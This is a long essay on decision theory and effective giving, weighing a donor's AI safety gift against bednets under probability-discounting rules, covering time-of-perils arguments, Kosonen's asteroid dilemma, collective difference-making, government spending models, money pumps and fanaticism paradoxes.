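A high p is enough to rule out discounting under a rule that compares p with the threshold, as tail discounting roughly does. Kosonen calls the claim that existential catastrophes are too improbable to count the "Low Risks Argument". With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, this claim fails on every estimate in the first table, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times that.

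Shivani passed this test even at 0.1%, but a higher estimate gives her a margin for error. If she estimated 10% and the true probability were a hundred times lower, it would still be ten times the threshold. If she estimated 0.1%, the same error might mean that the rule excludes the risk.

A higher probability of AI catastrophe also makes the gift worth more, provided its chance of preventing one is not discounted to zero. With 12 trillion future people at stake, a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them is worth 120,000 lives in expectation, up from 1,200 at 1 in 10 billion.

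### A danger that never ends

This hundredfold gain depends on treating AI as a danger that humanity faces once. The philosopher David Thorstad questions that assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. If the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one, so averting one catastrophe saves a much shorter future.

Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same probability of catastrophe, p. If people avert a catastrophe this century, they save the rest of this century's value, and have a 1 − p chance of surviving the next century, a (1 − p)² chance of surviving the one after, and so on. Counting this century as a full one, the expected number of centuries saved is

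1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

If Shivani's gift removes a fraction f of this century's risk, then d is f × p, and the gift is worth

f × p × v/p = f × v

The probability of catastrophe, p, cancels out. A hundredfold increase in p makes Shivani a hundred times more likely to avert a catastrophe, but the future she saves is a hundred times shorter.

With the same population and lifespans as before, about 13.75 billion people live in each century. Shivani's f is 1 in 10 million, so her gift is worth 1,375 lives. If p is 0.1%, she has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 100,000 years. If p is 10%, she has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving 1,000 years. Either way, the gift is still expected to save far more than the 2.5 lives from bednets, but the jump to 120,000 lives disappears. On the log-odds assumption, extreme pessimism reduces the gift's value even more, because f shrinks as p approaches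 1. If p is 99% a century, the gift would be worth only about 14 lives.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high while people learn to handle dangerous technologies but will later fall to a much lower level. Suppose the risk is 10% in this century and in each of the next three, and that only natural risks remain after that. Someone who averts a catastrophe now leaves humanity with a 73% chance of surviving the next three centuries and reaching a long future. Shivani's gift is then worth about 88,000 lives, compared with the original 120,000.

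This reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The gift would be worth only about 2,000 lives if the 10% risk lasted for another 50 centuries instead of three, and about 10,000 if it lasted for three centuries but then fell only to 1% a century.

Whether the risk will fall that far is speculative. One commenter on Thorstad's post expects people to spend more on staying alive as they become richer and smarter, which would lower the risk. The commenter also describes a much worse case, in which anyone who wants to destroy everything can do so. A larger population would then be more likely to contain such a person, and only very strong coordination could keep humanity safe.

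Anyone who accepts the most extreme estimates of AI risk but still hopes for a long future almost has to believe in a time of perils. A 10% risk every year would give humanity about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving a century. Christiano's figure makes more sense as the risk of a particular transition, since he thinks there may be a one in three chance of superintelligent AI within a year if developers do not slow down. If people got through that transition with AI under control, the danger might be much lower afterwards. But Thorstad's argument would still apply if each new generation of AI, or some other technology, brought a similar risk.

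None of this matters if Shivani's rule has already discounted the gift to zero. The length of the future matters to her only if the gift still counts, for example because she uses tail discounting or Monton's threshold.

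## Counting one act, a lifetime of acts or everyone's acts

Shivani has been testing a single gift against her threshold, but people rarely judge a single car journey or a single vote by itself. Supporters of probability discounting agree that some choices should be judged together. Shivani could combine her gift with those she will make in later years, or with the gifts of everyone else who supports AI safety, and check whether their combined probability of making a difference is above her threshold.

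### One person's repeated choices

Greaves and MacAskill point out that people act on small chances all the time. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt on such trips. They admit that these examples don't involve chances as small as 1 in 10 billion. The closest example they find is wearing a seatbelt on a one-mile drive, which has about a 1 in 1 billion chance of saving the driver's life, and they suspect that people wear seatbelts on short trips for other reasons.

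*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay defending probability discounting, replies that this comparison depends on the length of the journey. Someone who ignores chances of 1 in 1 billion would leave the seatbelt off for a one-mile drive. If they decided again at every mile, they would drive 500 miles without it, even though they would have worn it if they had considered the whole journey at the start. The essay proposes judging the policy of wearing a seatbelt instead. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is far too high to ignore.

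That figure is the risk of a fatal crash, so it corresponds to p. But if seatbelts prevent a third of these deaths, the lifetime chance that a seatbelt saves its wearer is about 1 in 300, which is still above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the similar example of crossing a British road without looking, which carries a risk of serious injury of roughly 8 in 1 million. Someone with Buffon's threshold would ignore that risk, but crossing that way once a day for 70 years would give them nearly a one in five chance of injury.

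Monton and Nicholas Smith reply to Isaacs that people should evaluate similar choices together, which works in the same way. As Kosonen describes it, nobody should ignore a possibility if its total probability across those choices is above the threshold. The reply depends on people being able to commit to future choices. A driver who knows they will never wear a seatbelt again after today cannot count the benefits of a lifetime of wearing one as a reason to wear one today.

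Pruss (2022) similarly suggests that a rule that trims improbable extremes should apply to policies instead of single decisions. Otherwise, someone who lived forever and kept turning down the same small chance of a gigantic benefit would almost certainly miss out on infinite value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, goes further and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value in each decision if they considered all their decisions together.

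Shivani's own series is short. If she gives $10,000 every year for forty years, her chance of making the difference rises fortyfold:

40 × 1 in 10 billion = 1 in 250 million

She would have to keep giving for 10,000 years to reach the regulators' threshold of 1 in 1 million. Grouping works for seatbelts because a daily driver makes more than 25,000 trips in 70 years. At Sempere's more optimistic average rate, forty gifts would have about a 1 in 185,000 chance, which passes the regulators' threshold but not Condorcet's or Buffon's. That figure assumes that later gifts achieve as much as the first and that nobody has settled the outcome before she makes them. Grouping doesn't change the result for the early-career researcher, whose d already covers a whole career.

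It is also unclear which choices are similar enough to group. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagines a person who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 miles by bicycle in their life. The risk of death from each is below the person's threshold, but the combined risk is above it. The essay's author suggests grouping all decisions that might kill a person. The commenter asks why the group should include only one person's decisions. Suppose 8 billion people each accept a 1 in 1 million risk of agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience, because their thresholds are slightly higher than that risk. About 8,000 will suffer agony, and everyone agrees this is worse than 8 billion inconveniences.

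The author is inclined to say that all 8 billion chose rationally and that 8,000 were unlucky, but would be more willing to add up the risks if each person's inconvenience protected someone else. Shivani's position is closer to this second case, since her gift is meant to protect other people.

### The asteroid

Kosonen argues that discounting goes wrong when many people act, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of an each-we dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does better by a theory's standard, but together they do worse by it. Her main example is an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid and a small launch cost.

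Suppose each system has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and each crew follows baseline state discounting with Buffon's threshold. A launch makes the difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so a crew's d falls as more crews launch.

| Other crews that launch | Chance that they save the Earth | One more crew's chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | 1 in 20,000 |
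| 20,000 | 63% | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 3 million |

In every row, the crew's chance of saving the Earth is below 1 in 10,000, so the crew ignores that possibility, counts only the cost of launching, and does nothing. If all the crews reason this way, the asteroid hits, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. The crews all want the same thing and accept the same theory, so the problem is not selfishness, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by letting the others down.

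Ignoring improbable outcomes instead of improbable differences does not solve the problem. Kosonen describes a second case with many asteroids. Each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. Each crew can target only one asteroid, so under naive discounting every crew ignores its own.

Tail discounting handles the single asteroid better, but not perfectly. If nobody else launches, one crew can raise the chance of survival only to 1 in 20,000, so survival falls entirely within the best 1 in 10,000 outcomes, which the rule ignores. Once two other crews have launched, survival is probable enough to fill that tail, and the next launch counts in full. Tail discounting doesn't create this problem for Shivani, because humanity is likely to survive this century whether or not she gives.

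### Votes and flights

Voting is similar. Parfit observed that one vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, but would affect millions of people if it did. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of electing it, the vote is worth $500 in expectation. Kosonen points out that people who discount small probabilities cannot use this argument, because they ignore the chance it depends on.

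*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of casting the deciding vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. If so, a person with the regulators' threshold could never vote for the chance of deciding an election with more than 10 million voters. The same difficulty arises with signing a petition or joining a protest.

Aviation risks are better measured. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than 1 in 1 million flights. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped one briefing would almost certainly land safely, but flying is safe because nearly all pilots, engineers and inspectors take their precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* concludes that people should not dismiss a risk if it reaches 1 in 1 million "on at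 least one reasonable way to slice it".

The pilots' case differs from Shivani's in two important ways. An airline can require every pilot to prepare, but no one can require other donors to fund AI safety. Records of past flights also show that preparation works, while there is no record of averted AI catastrophes. Still, the cases are similar enough to show that an effort isn't foolish merely because one person's chance of making a difference is tiny.

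A reader made a similar point in reply to Thornley's story about God's coin, arguing that if a huge number of small actions would together make a large difference, it would be absurd to reject every one of them because each has a tiny effect. The reader accepted that humanity's decision about how many people should work on AI safety differs from one person's decision to join them.

### Adding up everyone's chances

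Kosonen's solution, which she calls collective difference-making, is that people should take others' choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making the difference. She describes two ways to do this.

One option is to lower each person's threshold until each-we dilemmas no longer arise. For Shivani, this could mean a threshold at or below 1 in 10 billion. But how low the threshold must be depends on how people divide the work. If donors raised $1 billion in gifts of one cent, each gift would have a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of making the difference. Anyone whose threshold was low enough to count those gifts would also have to count the mugger's promise, because Pascal gave it the same probability.

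The other way is to keep the threshold and compare it with the group's total chance. If the total is large enough, nobody in the group discounts their own chance. Shivani then gives her 1 in 10 billion its full weight, and her gift is again worth about 1,200 lives in expectation. She uses the total only to decide whether she may ignore her own chance, not to claim credit for the whole group's success.

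On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $1 billion of AI safety spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.001 × 0.01) of averting a catastrophe. That is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but below Buffon's of 1 in 10,000. If the probability of catastrophe is instead 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the chance of averting one is 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

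| Probability of catastrophe, p | Shivani's d | Chance for $1 billion | Thresholds the group reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Monton, regulators, Condorcet |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | All four |
| 5% | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2,000 | All four |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | All four |

High estimates of p therefore matter more when Shivani counts the group. No value of p raises her own gift above the regulators' threshold, but the group reaches Buffon's threshold once p is 1%. A donor who uses Buffon's threshold and counts the group has good reason to care whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the researchers' 5% is closer to the truth.

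Reaching the threshold does not always restore a gift's full value. Under baseline tail discounting, with Condorcet's threshold and p at 0.1%, only the excess over the threshold would count, which is about 31% of the value of the group's work. If the members split that value in proportion to their gifts, Shivani's gift would be worth about 370 lives, still far more than the 2.5 from bednets.

### Shared failures

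Adding up small chances works only if they are sufficiently independent. In a footnote, Kosonen imagines an enormous number of people who all face Pascal's mugger. Their chances of a reward all depend on whether the mugger has magic powers. If a million people pay him, the chance that any of them receives the reward is therefore still 1 in 10 quadrillion, and they will probably all lose their wallets. Collective difference-making therefore does not require them to pay.

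A shared fatal flaw would also make the asteroid defences useless as a group. Suppose they all use the same guidance software, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of working. One launch is enough if the software works, but otherwise all 100,000 miss. The group's chance of success is then 1 in 20,000 instead of 99.3%.

AI safety lies between these extremes. Different projects can succeed or fail separately, but they may depend on the same assumptions about how advanced AI will work, and they may all need AI companies to adopt what researchers discover. Suppose there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the present kind of work can help at all. If p is 0.1%, the group's chance can never exceed 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, however much money it raises. If p is 5%, the limit is 1 in 400, which is well above the threshold.

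This means that Shivani cannot assume a group ten times larger has ten times the chance. Funding several approaches that could succeed for different reasons would raise the limit. The limit is not a reason for her to reduce the 1 in 100,000 figure, because Greaves and MacAskill's 1% should already allow for the possibility that the work fails.

### Why a group's chance might matter to one person

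Even if the group's chance is large enough, Shivani controls only her own $10,000. Kosonen briefly considers four answers to why she should care what 100,000 such gifts could do.

One view is that groups, like individuals, have reasons for action. The philosopher Alexander Dietz argues that people may have a reason to do something together even if they have never coordinated and never will. If the group has a reason to prevent a catastrophe, each member may have a reason to do their part. The crews would then have a reason to launch even if no single launch would be decisive.

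The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help bring about a result without making the difference to it. A vote can help a candidate win even if the candidate would have won without it. This is possible when the result might still fail to happen because too few people act. A campaign for AI regulation could fit, because it might fail for lack of support. A research grant with a small chance of producing a crucial discovery fits less well. Kosonen notes that Nefsky may not extend her theory to Asteroid, where each launch has its own small chance of success whatever the others do.

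These two views explain why Shivani has some reason to support AI safety, but not how strong that reason is. She has to weigh it against the two or three people bednets would save. Donors to malaria charities also belong to a group that does a great deal of good together, so belonging to such a group cannot by itself favour AI safety.

Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that every crew stay on the ground would be disastrous, so the crews should launch. Kosonen thinks the theory would presumably also require Shivani to reduce existential risks. But if everyone followed a rule to give only to AI safety, nobody would buy bednets, so the best rule would probably divide money between causes and change as those causes grew.

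Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen, even if the act does not cause all of it. If other donors think much as Shivani does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too, so she can reason almost as if she were choosing for all of them. To reach the regulators' threshold, her choice would have to be correlated with about 10,000 gifts like hers, worth $100 million in total. Reaching Buffon's would take a million gifts, or $10 billion, which is several times the field's expected funding for 2026.

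One donor's choice is probably not such strong evidence about so many others. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, finds evidential decision theory plausible but thinks it makes enough difference only if one counts similar people across a vast, perhaps infinite, multiverse. The commenter considers such a multiverse fairly likely, but many donors would hesitate to base a $10,000 decision on it. Kosonen mentions an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that an altruist who is unsure whether to accept the theory should still generally act as though it were true, because more is at stake if their choices are linked to other people's.

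### Whose choices count

Collective difference-making also needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, aliens or AI systems. Evidential decision theory would include people to the extent that they resemble the person choosing. Another answer is to include everyone who takes part in the same joint effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tentatively suggests including everyone who takes the same action.

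The choice of group can decide whether Shivani's gift counts. The group that spends $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which passes the regulators' threshold. If the group contained only small donors who gave $50 million between them, its chance would be 1 in 2 million, which is below the threshold. A commenter on the essay asks whether the group should also include the people creating the problem. If Shivani includes the companies racing to build advanced AI, the group as a whole may be making a catastrophe more likely.

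The essay does not apply its grouping consistently. It counts a $10 gift as part of humanity's strategy for reducing existential risk, but says that donors may ignore an independent researcher whose work would reduce the risk by 1 in 10²⁰. If donors can judge a small gift by the whole effort's chance of success, it is not clear why they cannot judge a grant to the researcher the same way. A sensible rule could count the researcher's chance and still reject the grant because its expected value is too low, but the essay would reject it even when the future is so large that expected value favours it.

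Collective difference-making also lets distant events change what Shivani should do. Most people would expect her ranking of two options not to depend on what happens in a part of the world that neither option affects, a principle philosophers call separability. Kosonen explains that collective difference-making violates it. Under this rule, a lone crew with a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the difference should stay on the ground, but the same crew should launch if enough others face the same choice. In the earlier table, the crew should launch when its chance is only 1 in 3 million, but do nothing when its chance is 150 times higher.

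A narrower group reduces this problem but creates more each-we dilemmas. In another of Kosonen's cases, asteroids are heading towards many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. With 100,000 planets and a 1 in 20,000 chance for each system, five planets would survive on average if everyone tried. But if the inhabitants count only their own planet's chance, they discount it and don't try. A group that includes everyone in the universe avoids this, but might be so large that its members never discount anything.

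The objection from separability may not be decisive. Kosonen cites a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that, given a modest further assumption, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of value. Many theories therefore have to give up one of the two. Still, it is strange for a donor on Earth to need information about donors in another galaxy.

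Even if Shivani knew who belonged to the group, she would not know how many of them faced similar choices. Kosonen describes a case in which this uncertainty makes the reasoning circular, because there is a tiny probability that countless other people face choices like Shivani's. If she ignores that possibility, the group is small, which seems to justify ignoring it, but if she counts it, the group is enormous, which seems to justify counting it. Kosonen also leaves open whether the others need only face similar choices or must also refuse to discount. If the other crews are certain to stay on the ground, it is hard to see why the success all the crews could have had together would be a reason for one to launch alone.

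The commenter on *Summary* raises a more basic objection. A utilitarian who judges individual acts compares the possible effects of the available options. The chance that 100,000 donors would succeed together is not an effect of any of Shivani's options unless her choice influences theirs. The commenter is also unpersuaded by asking what would happen if everyone followed the same procedure. People cannot choose everyone else's procedure, and adopting one that would work well if everyone followed it may lead to worse results in practice.

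This objection is weaker against grouping one person's choices over time. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* observes that a driver who finds a reason to skip the seatbelt today can use the same reason tomorrow, so today's decision may affect the driver's lifetime risk. A typical donor has almost no such influence over humanity's strategy for preventing catastrophe.

### Kosonen's dilemma

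Kosonen does not try to settle these disputes, because she thinks either answer defeats the argument that one person's chance of improving the far future is too small to count. If collective difference-making is plausible, Shivani should consider the group's chance, which is large enough to count. If it is implausible, probability discounting leads to disasters like the one in Asteroid, which makes discounting implausible too.

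The first half depends on numbers a discounter can dispute. With Buffon's threshold and p at 0.1%, $1 billion is not enough, and shared failures might also keep a much larger group below the threshold. So a donor could accept collective difference-making and still buy bednets. This reply weakens as p rises, and at 5% it requires a threshold above 1 in 2,000, which is higher than any of the four proposals Shivani has considered.

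The second half is a serious problem for anyone who thinks discounting is the best way for impartial people to do good. The crews share a goal, and by following the theory they fail to achieve it when success was almost certain. The problem is less serious for someone who, like Nicholas Smith, claims only that people may ignore small probabilities. On that view the crews may launch, but none of them would be irrational to let the asteroid hit. Someone could also accept the result, as the commenter on *Summary* is prepared to do, on the grounds that people are responsible for their own options and not for the combined effect of everyone's choices.

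Kosonen's dilemma therefore makes it harder to dismiss AI safety work on the grounds that one person's chance of making a difference is small, but it does not prove that Shivani should give. If she abandons discounting altogether because of Asteroid, she needs another way to refuse the mugger. If she instead wants to keep discounting and count collectively, she needs a principled reason to include other AI safety donors in her group.

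### A government's decision

A government can avoid much of this dispute because one budget can pay for the whole effort. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares the lives that spending might save with the consumption people would give up. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones starts with a 1% risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade, and assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending equal to one year's gross domestic product (GDP) removes half of the part that can be eliminated, and a second year's GDP removes half of what is left. If a country spends a share s of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

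0.5% + 0.5% × ½^(10s)

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The reduction of about 1 in 300 is above all four thresholds, so a government could use any of them and reach the same answer.

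These figures are very uncertain, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article from Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. But the best amount was zero in 33% of simulations, mainly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. Jones notes that it would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, with everything else the same. A government that cares only about people alive today therefore has a reason to ask how high p is, even if it never discounts small probabilities.

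The conclusion does not easily apply to Shivani. In Jones's main model, spending 1% of US GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion and reduce the risk by about 1 in 3,000. That is roughly $900 billion per basis point, ninety times Greaves and MacAskill's price. At that price, her $10,000 would have about a 1 in 900 billion chance of making the difference. Jones can justify enormous government spending even if each dollar reduces risk far less than Shivani's original estimate assumed.

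Growiec and Prettner (2025) use another economic model to conclude that governments spend too little on AI safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask what risk a planner acting for society would accept in return for much faster economic growth. They find that even if advanced AI raised growth to 30% a year, people should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They think that if nobody can stop its development, the world should spend far more on safety.

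However, extra spending eventually becomes less worthwhile. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the usual case for reducing existential risk covers only the next dollars spent, and gives little indication of how quickly the benefits would decline. In their illustrative model, each doubling of spending has the same benefit, and the world starts by spending about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its GDP, on reducing existential risks. If the next dollar does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the best total is about 0.25% of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best total is about 71%.

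Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable people could hold either view, because estimates of the future population differ so widely. They also doubt that the larger figure would require everyone to live on rice and beans while working in safety laboratories. Once the most targeted projects had enough money, the best remaining ways to reduce risk might include improving education and government, which would also help people alive today. Shivani's decision still depends on what the next $10,000 can do. Even if everyone together should spend far more on AI safety, her gift could do more good elsewhere once enough other people had given.

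## Whether threshold rules are sound enough to act on

Suppose Shivani uses baseline state discounting with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and counts only her own gift. The rule gives her AI safety gift no value, so she buys bednets. She might hesitate to rely on it, because philosophers have found cases in which threshold rules give very strange advice. But they have found similar problems with views that count every chance, so a strange result is not enough reason to switch to one of those views.

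### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and removes a thousandth of the remaining chance, which seems a very good deal. The person accepts 50,000 trades, ends up with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night when the ticket doesn't work.

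There are three ways to respond. A timid person refuses one of the trades, however large the next prize. A reckless person accepts that the last ticket is better than the certain year, which is essentially fanaticism. The third response is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

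A threshold makes Shivani timid. With Buffon's threshold, she accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next, even if the devil offers to multiply the prize by a trillion instead of ten. By then she has already swapped a certain year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of the prize. The rule therefore stops her too early if each trade is worth taking, but far too late to leave her likely to survive.

This argument alone may not persuade her to give up the rule. Even Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, concedes that refusing one of the trades has no obvious problem except that it seems wrong, and to many people recklessness seems worse.

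Beckstead and Thomas give a second chain that is harder to dismiss. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Almost anyone would want the modification. But if Shivani's threshold were 9.95%, she would refuse it, because she would count the original 10% chance and ignore both of the new ones. A realistic threshold causes the same problem at smaller probabilities.

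### Paying for what was free

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Many philosophers take this as a sign that the person's preferences are irrational. Kosonen describes one that she thinks makes probability discounting much less plausible.

Suppose Shivani has a 1 in 4 chance of winning control of a charitable fund. Unless she intervenes, the fund will buy bednets and save 250 lives. If she wins, she can move the money to an AI project with a 1 in 5,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That chance is twice her threshold, so she would move the money. But before the draw, her plan to win and move the money has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is below her threshold, so she ignores it. Someone now offers to commit the fund to bednets for a $10 fee, payable whether or not she wins.

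| Plan | Possible benefit | Fee | Her ranking before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer and keep the bednets | 1 in 4 chance of saving 250 lives | None | Best |
| Pay to commit the fund to bednets | 1 in 4 chance of saving 250 lives | $10 | Second |
| Refuse the offer and move the money if she wins | 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe | None | Worst |

Shivani can predict that she will move the money if she wins, so refusing the offer leads to the plan she ranks worst. She therefore pays $10 for something she could have had free. Her preferences violate independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then a 1 in 4 chance of A is better than a 1 in 4 chance of B, provided the result is otherwise the same. Under a threshold rule, dividing both probabilities by four can push one of them below the threshold, where the rule ignores it.

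Monton and Nicholas Smith recommend judging similar choices together, but Kosonen points out that this does not help here. Another solution is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Shivani would refuse the fee, resolve to keep the bednets, and not move the money if she won, even though by then she would prefer to.

Kosonen shows that resolute choice has a much worse result in another case. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that Shivani will have to decide whether a dangerous programme goes ahead. If it does, it has a 49% chance of killing a million people and otherwise earns a charity one dollar. If she cancels it, the charity gets nothing. If the decision never comes up, the charity gets the dollar anyway. At the start, a plan to go ahead has a 0.98 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is just below her threshold, so she ignores it. A plan to cancel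 has a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing the dollar, which is high enough for her to count. She therefore resolves to go ahead. If the decision does come up, she must then take a 49% risk of a million deaths to earn the charity a dollar.

Rejecting resolute choice does not remove this problem. If someone offered Shivani a way to bind herself in advance, her rule would still require her to accept it. The rule can lead her to a terrible choice even if nobody exploits her.

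Under a different policy, self-regulation, she avoids any option that will lead her to follow a plan she would reject in a direct choice among all the plans. With the fund, paying leads to her second choice and refusing leads to her third. She would reject both in a direct choice, so self-regulation gives her no guidance. A narrower rule against paying for a plan she could get for less would save her the $10 but leave her with the plan she ranks worst. Kosonen sees no good reason to forbid paying more than necessary while allowing her to end up with her worst plan.

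How much this matters depends on what money pumps prove. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists the usual objections, including that people could avoid being money-pumped by looking ahead and that such arguments prove too much. Gustafsson still finds the argument for independence compelling. Looking ahead does not help Shivani with the fund, because it is the reason she pays.

She might instead reject AI safety because its odds are so poorly known, without using a threshold. Philosophers call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and it can also cost people money for nothing. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a simple money pump argument against it. Unlike the standard arguments, their argument does not assume that a rational person expects to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

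### Fanatical verdicts or circles

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that supporters of threshold rules must accept either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences. Tarsney (2023) proves a more general result in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, and a small version of his proof shows how the problem arises.

Suppose there are ten equally likely cases, and Shivani starts with a plan that saves 11 lives in each. She is then offered ten changes to the plan, one at a time. Each change saves one more life in nine of the cases and ten fewer in the other.

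| Plan | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Cases 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| After one trade | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| After ten trades | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If her threshold is just above 10% and she compares each offer with the plan she currently has, she ignores the loss every time and accepts all ten trades. She ends up certain to save 10 lives instead of 11. She prefers the plan she started with, so her preferences are circular.

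Baseline state discounting can avoid the circle by comparing everything with the original plan. Shivani then accepts the first trade and refuses the second, because the two together carry a 20% chance of loss. But this means refusing a 90% chance of an extra life because of a 10% risk, which she had said was small enough to ignore. Her answer also depends on which plan she started with. If she had inherited the second plan from someone else, she would have accepted the second trade.

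Tail discounting never produces cyclic preferences, but it faces the other side of Cibinel's dilemma. Tarsney notes that when the chance of extinction is near 50%, tail discounting gives a tiny reduction in that chance as much weight as expected value does. He also constructs a rule, quantile discounting, that always prefers a guaranteed improvement to a sufficiently small reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Under this rule, with a high enough threshold, Shivani should buy bednets however large the future might be. However, quantile discounting sometimes produces cyclic preferences.

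The circles are less worrying in practice because they can be very long. Someone who ignores differences below 1 in 10¹⁵ needs at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete one. Even with Buffon's threshold, the example would need about 10,000 trades, and Shivani is making only one gift. The danger is greater for a large group whose members each take one step, as the crews facing the asteroid did.

### What happened in ancient Egypt

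Wilkinson's main argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on parts of the world that those choices cannot affect. Suppose Shivani cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including the lives of ancient Egyptians. Her gift cannot change those lives, so it seems absurd that they should affect where she gives.

The argument relies on stochastic dominance, which favours an option if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If only the lives saved by Shivani's gifts count, neither gift dominates the other, because bednets are more likely to save at least one life and AI safety is more likely to save a trillion. But suppose she is also very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. Adding 2.5 lives to a vast, unknown total hardly changes its chance of reaching any particular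 level. A 1 in 10 billion chance of adding 12 trillion lives can raise that chance by more at every level, in which case the AI safety gift dominates.

Wilkinson's example uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an unusually high chance of extreme values. It is wide enough if its scale is at least the certain benefit divided by the small probability:

2.5 lives ÷ (1 in 10 billion) = 25 billion lives

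On this distribution, Shivani would think there was a 50% chance that her best guess about the rest of the world was off by more than 25 billion lives. Someone could be that unsure about every inhabited planet in the universe, but not about ancient Egypt.

The result is stranger when research could resolve the uncertainty. In Wilkinson's example, Shivani is uncertain about the value of the Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose she rejects fanaticism and thinks known facts about the distant past should not affect her ranking. She knows that if she spent years studying the civilisation and learned its exact value, she would prefer the bednets whatever she found. Yet until she does that research, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer AI safety.

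However, this argument does not apply to baseline discounting, the rule under which Shivani should ignore AI safety. Baseline discounting compares each gift with doing nothing, and the value of ancient Egypt is the same either way, so it cancels out. By following this rule, she gives up stochastic dominance, which Wilkinson finds overwhelmingly plausible. A donor who mainly wants to make a difference may not mind giving it up, but one who cares only about how well the world goes has no obvious reason to. The argument does apply to tail discounting, which is based on total value, but tail discounting already counts Shivani's gift as long as the chance of catastrophe is high enough.

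### Trouble for the fanatics

People who accept fanaticism can fall into the same inconsistency as the student of the Indus Valley. Suppose Shivani must choose between two separate St. Petersburg games with prizes in lives saved, one of which always saves an extra life. That game is better by stochastic dominance. But if she could learn its result before choosing, she would prefer the other game, because any result is a finite number of lives and the other game's expected value is infinite. She therefore knows in advance that she would change her mind whatever she learned.

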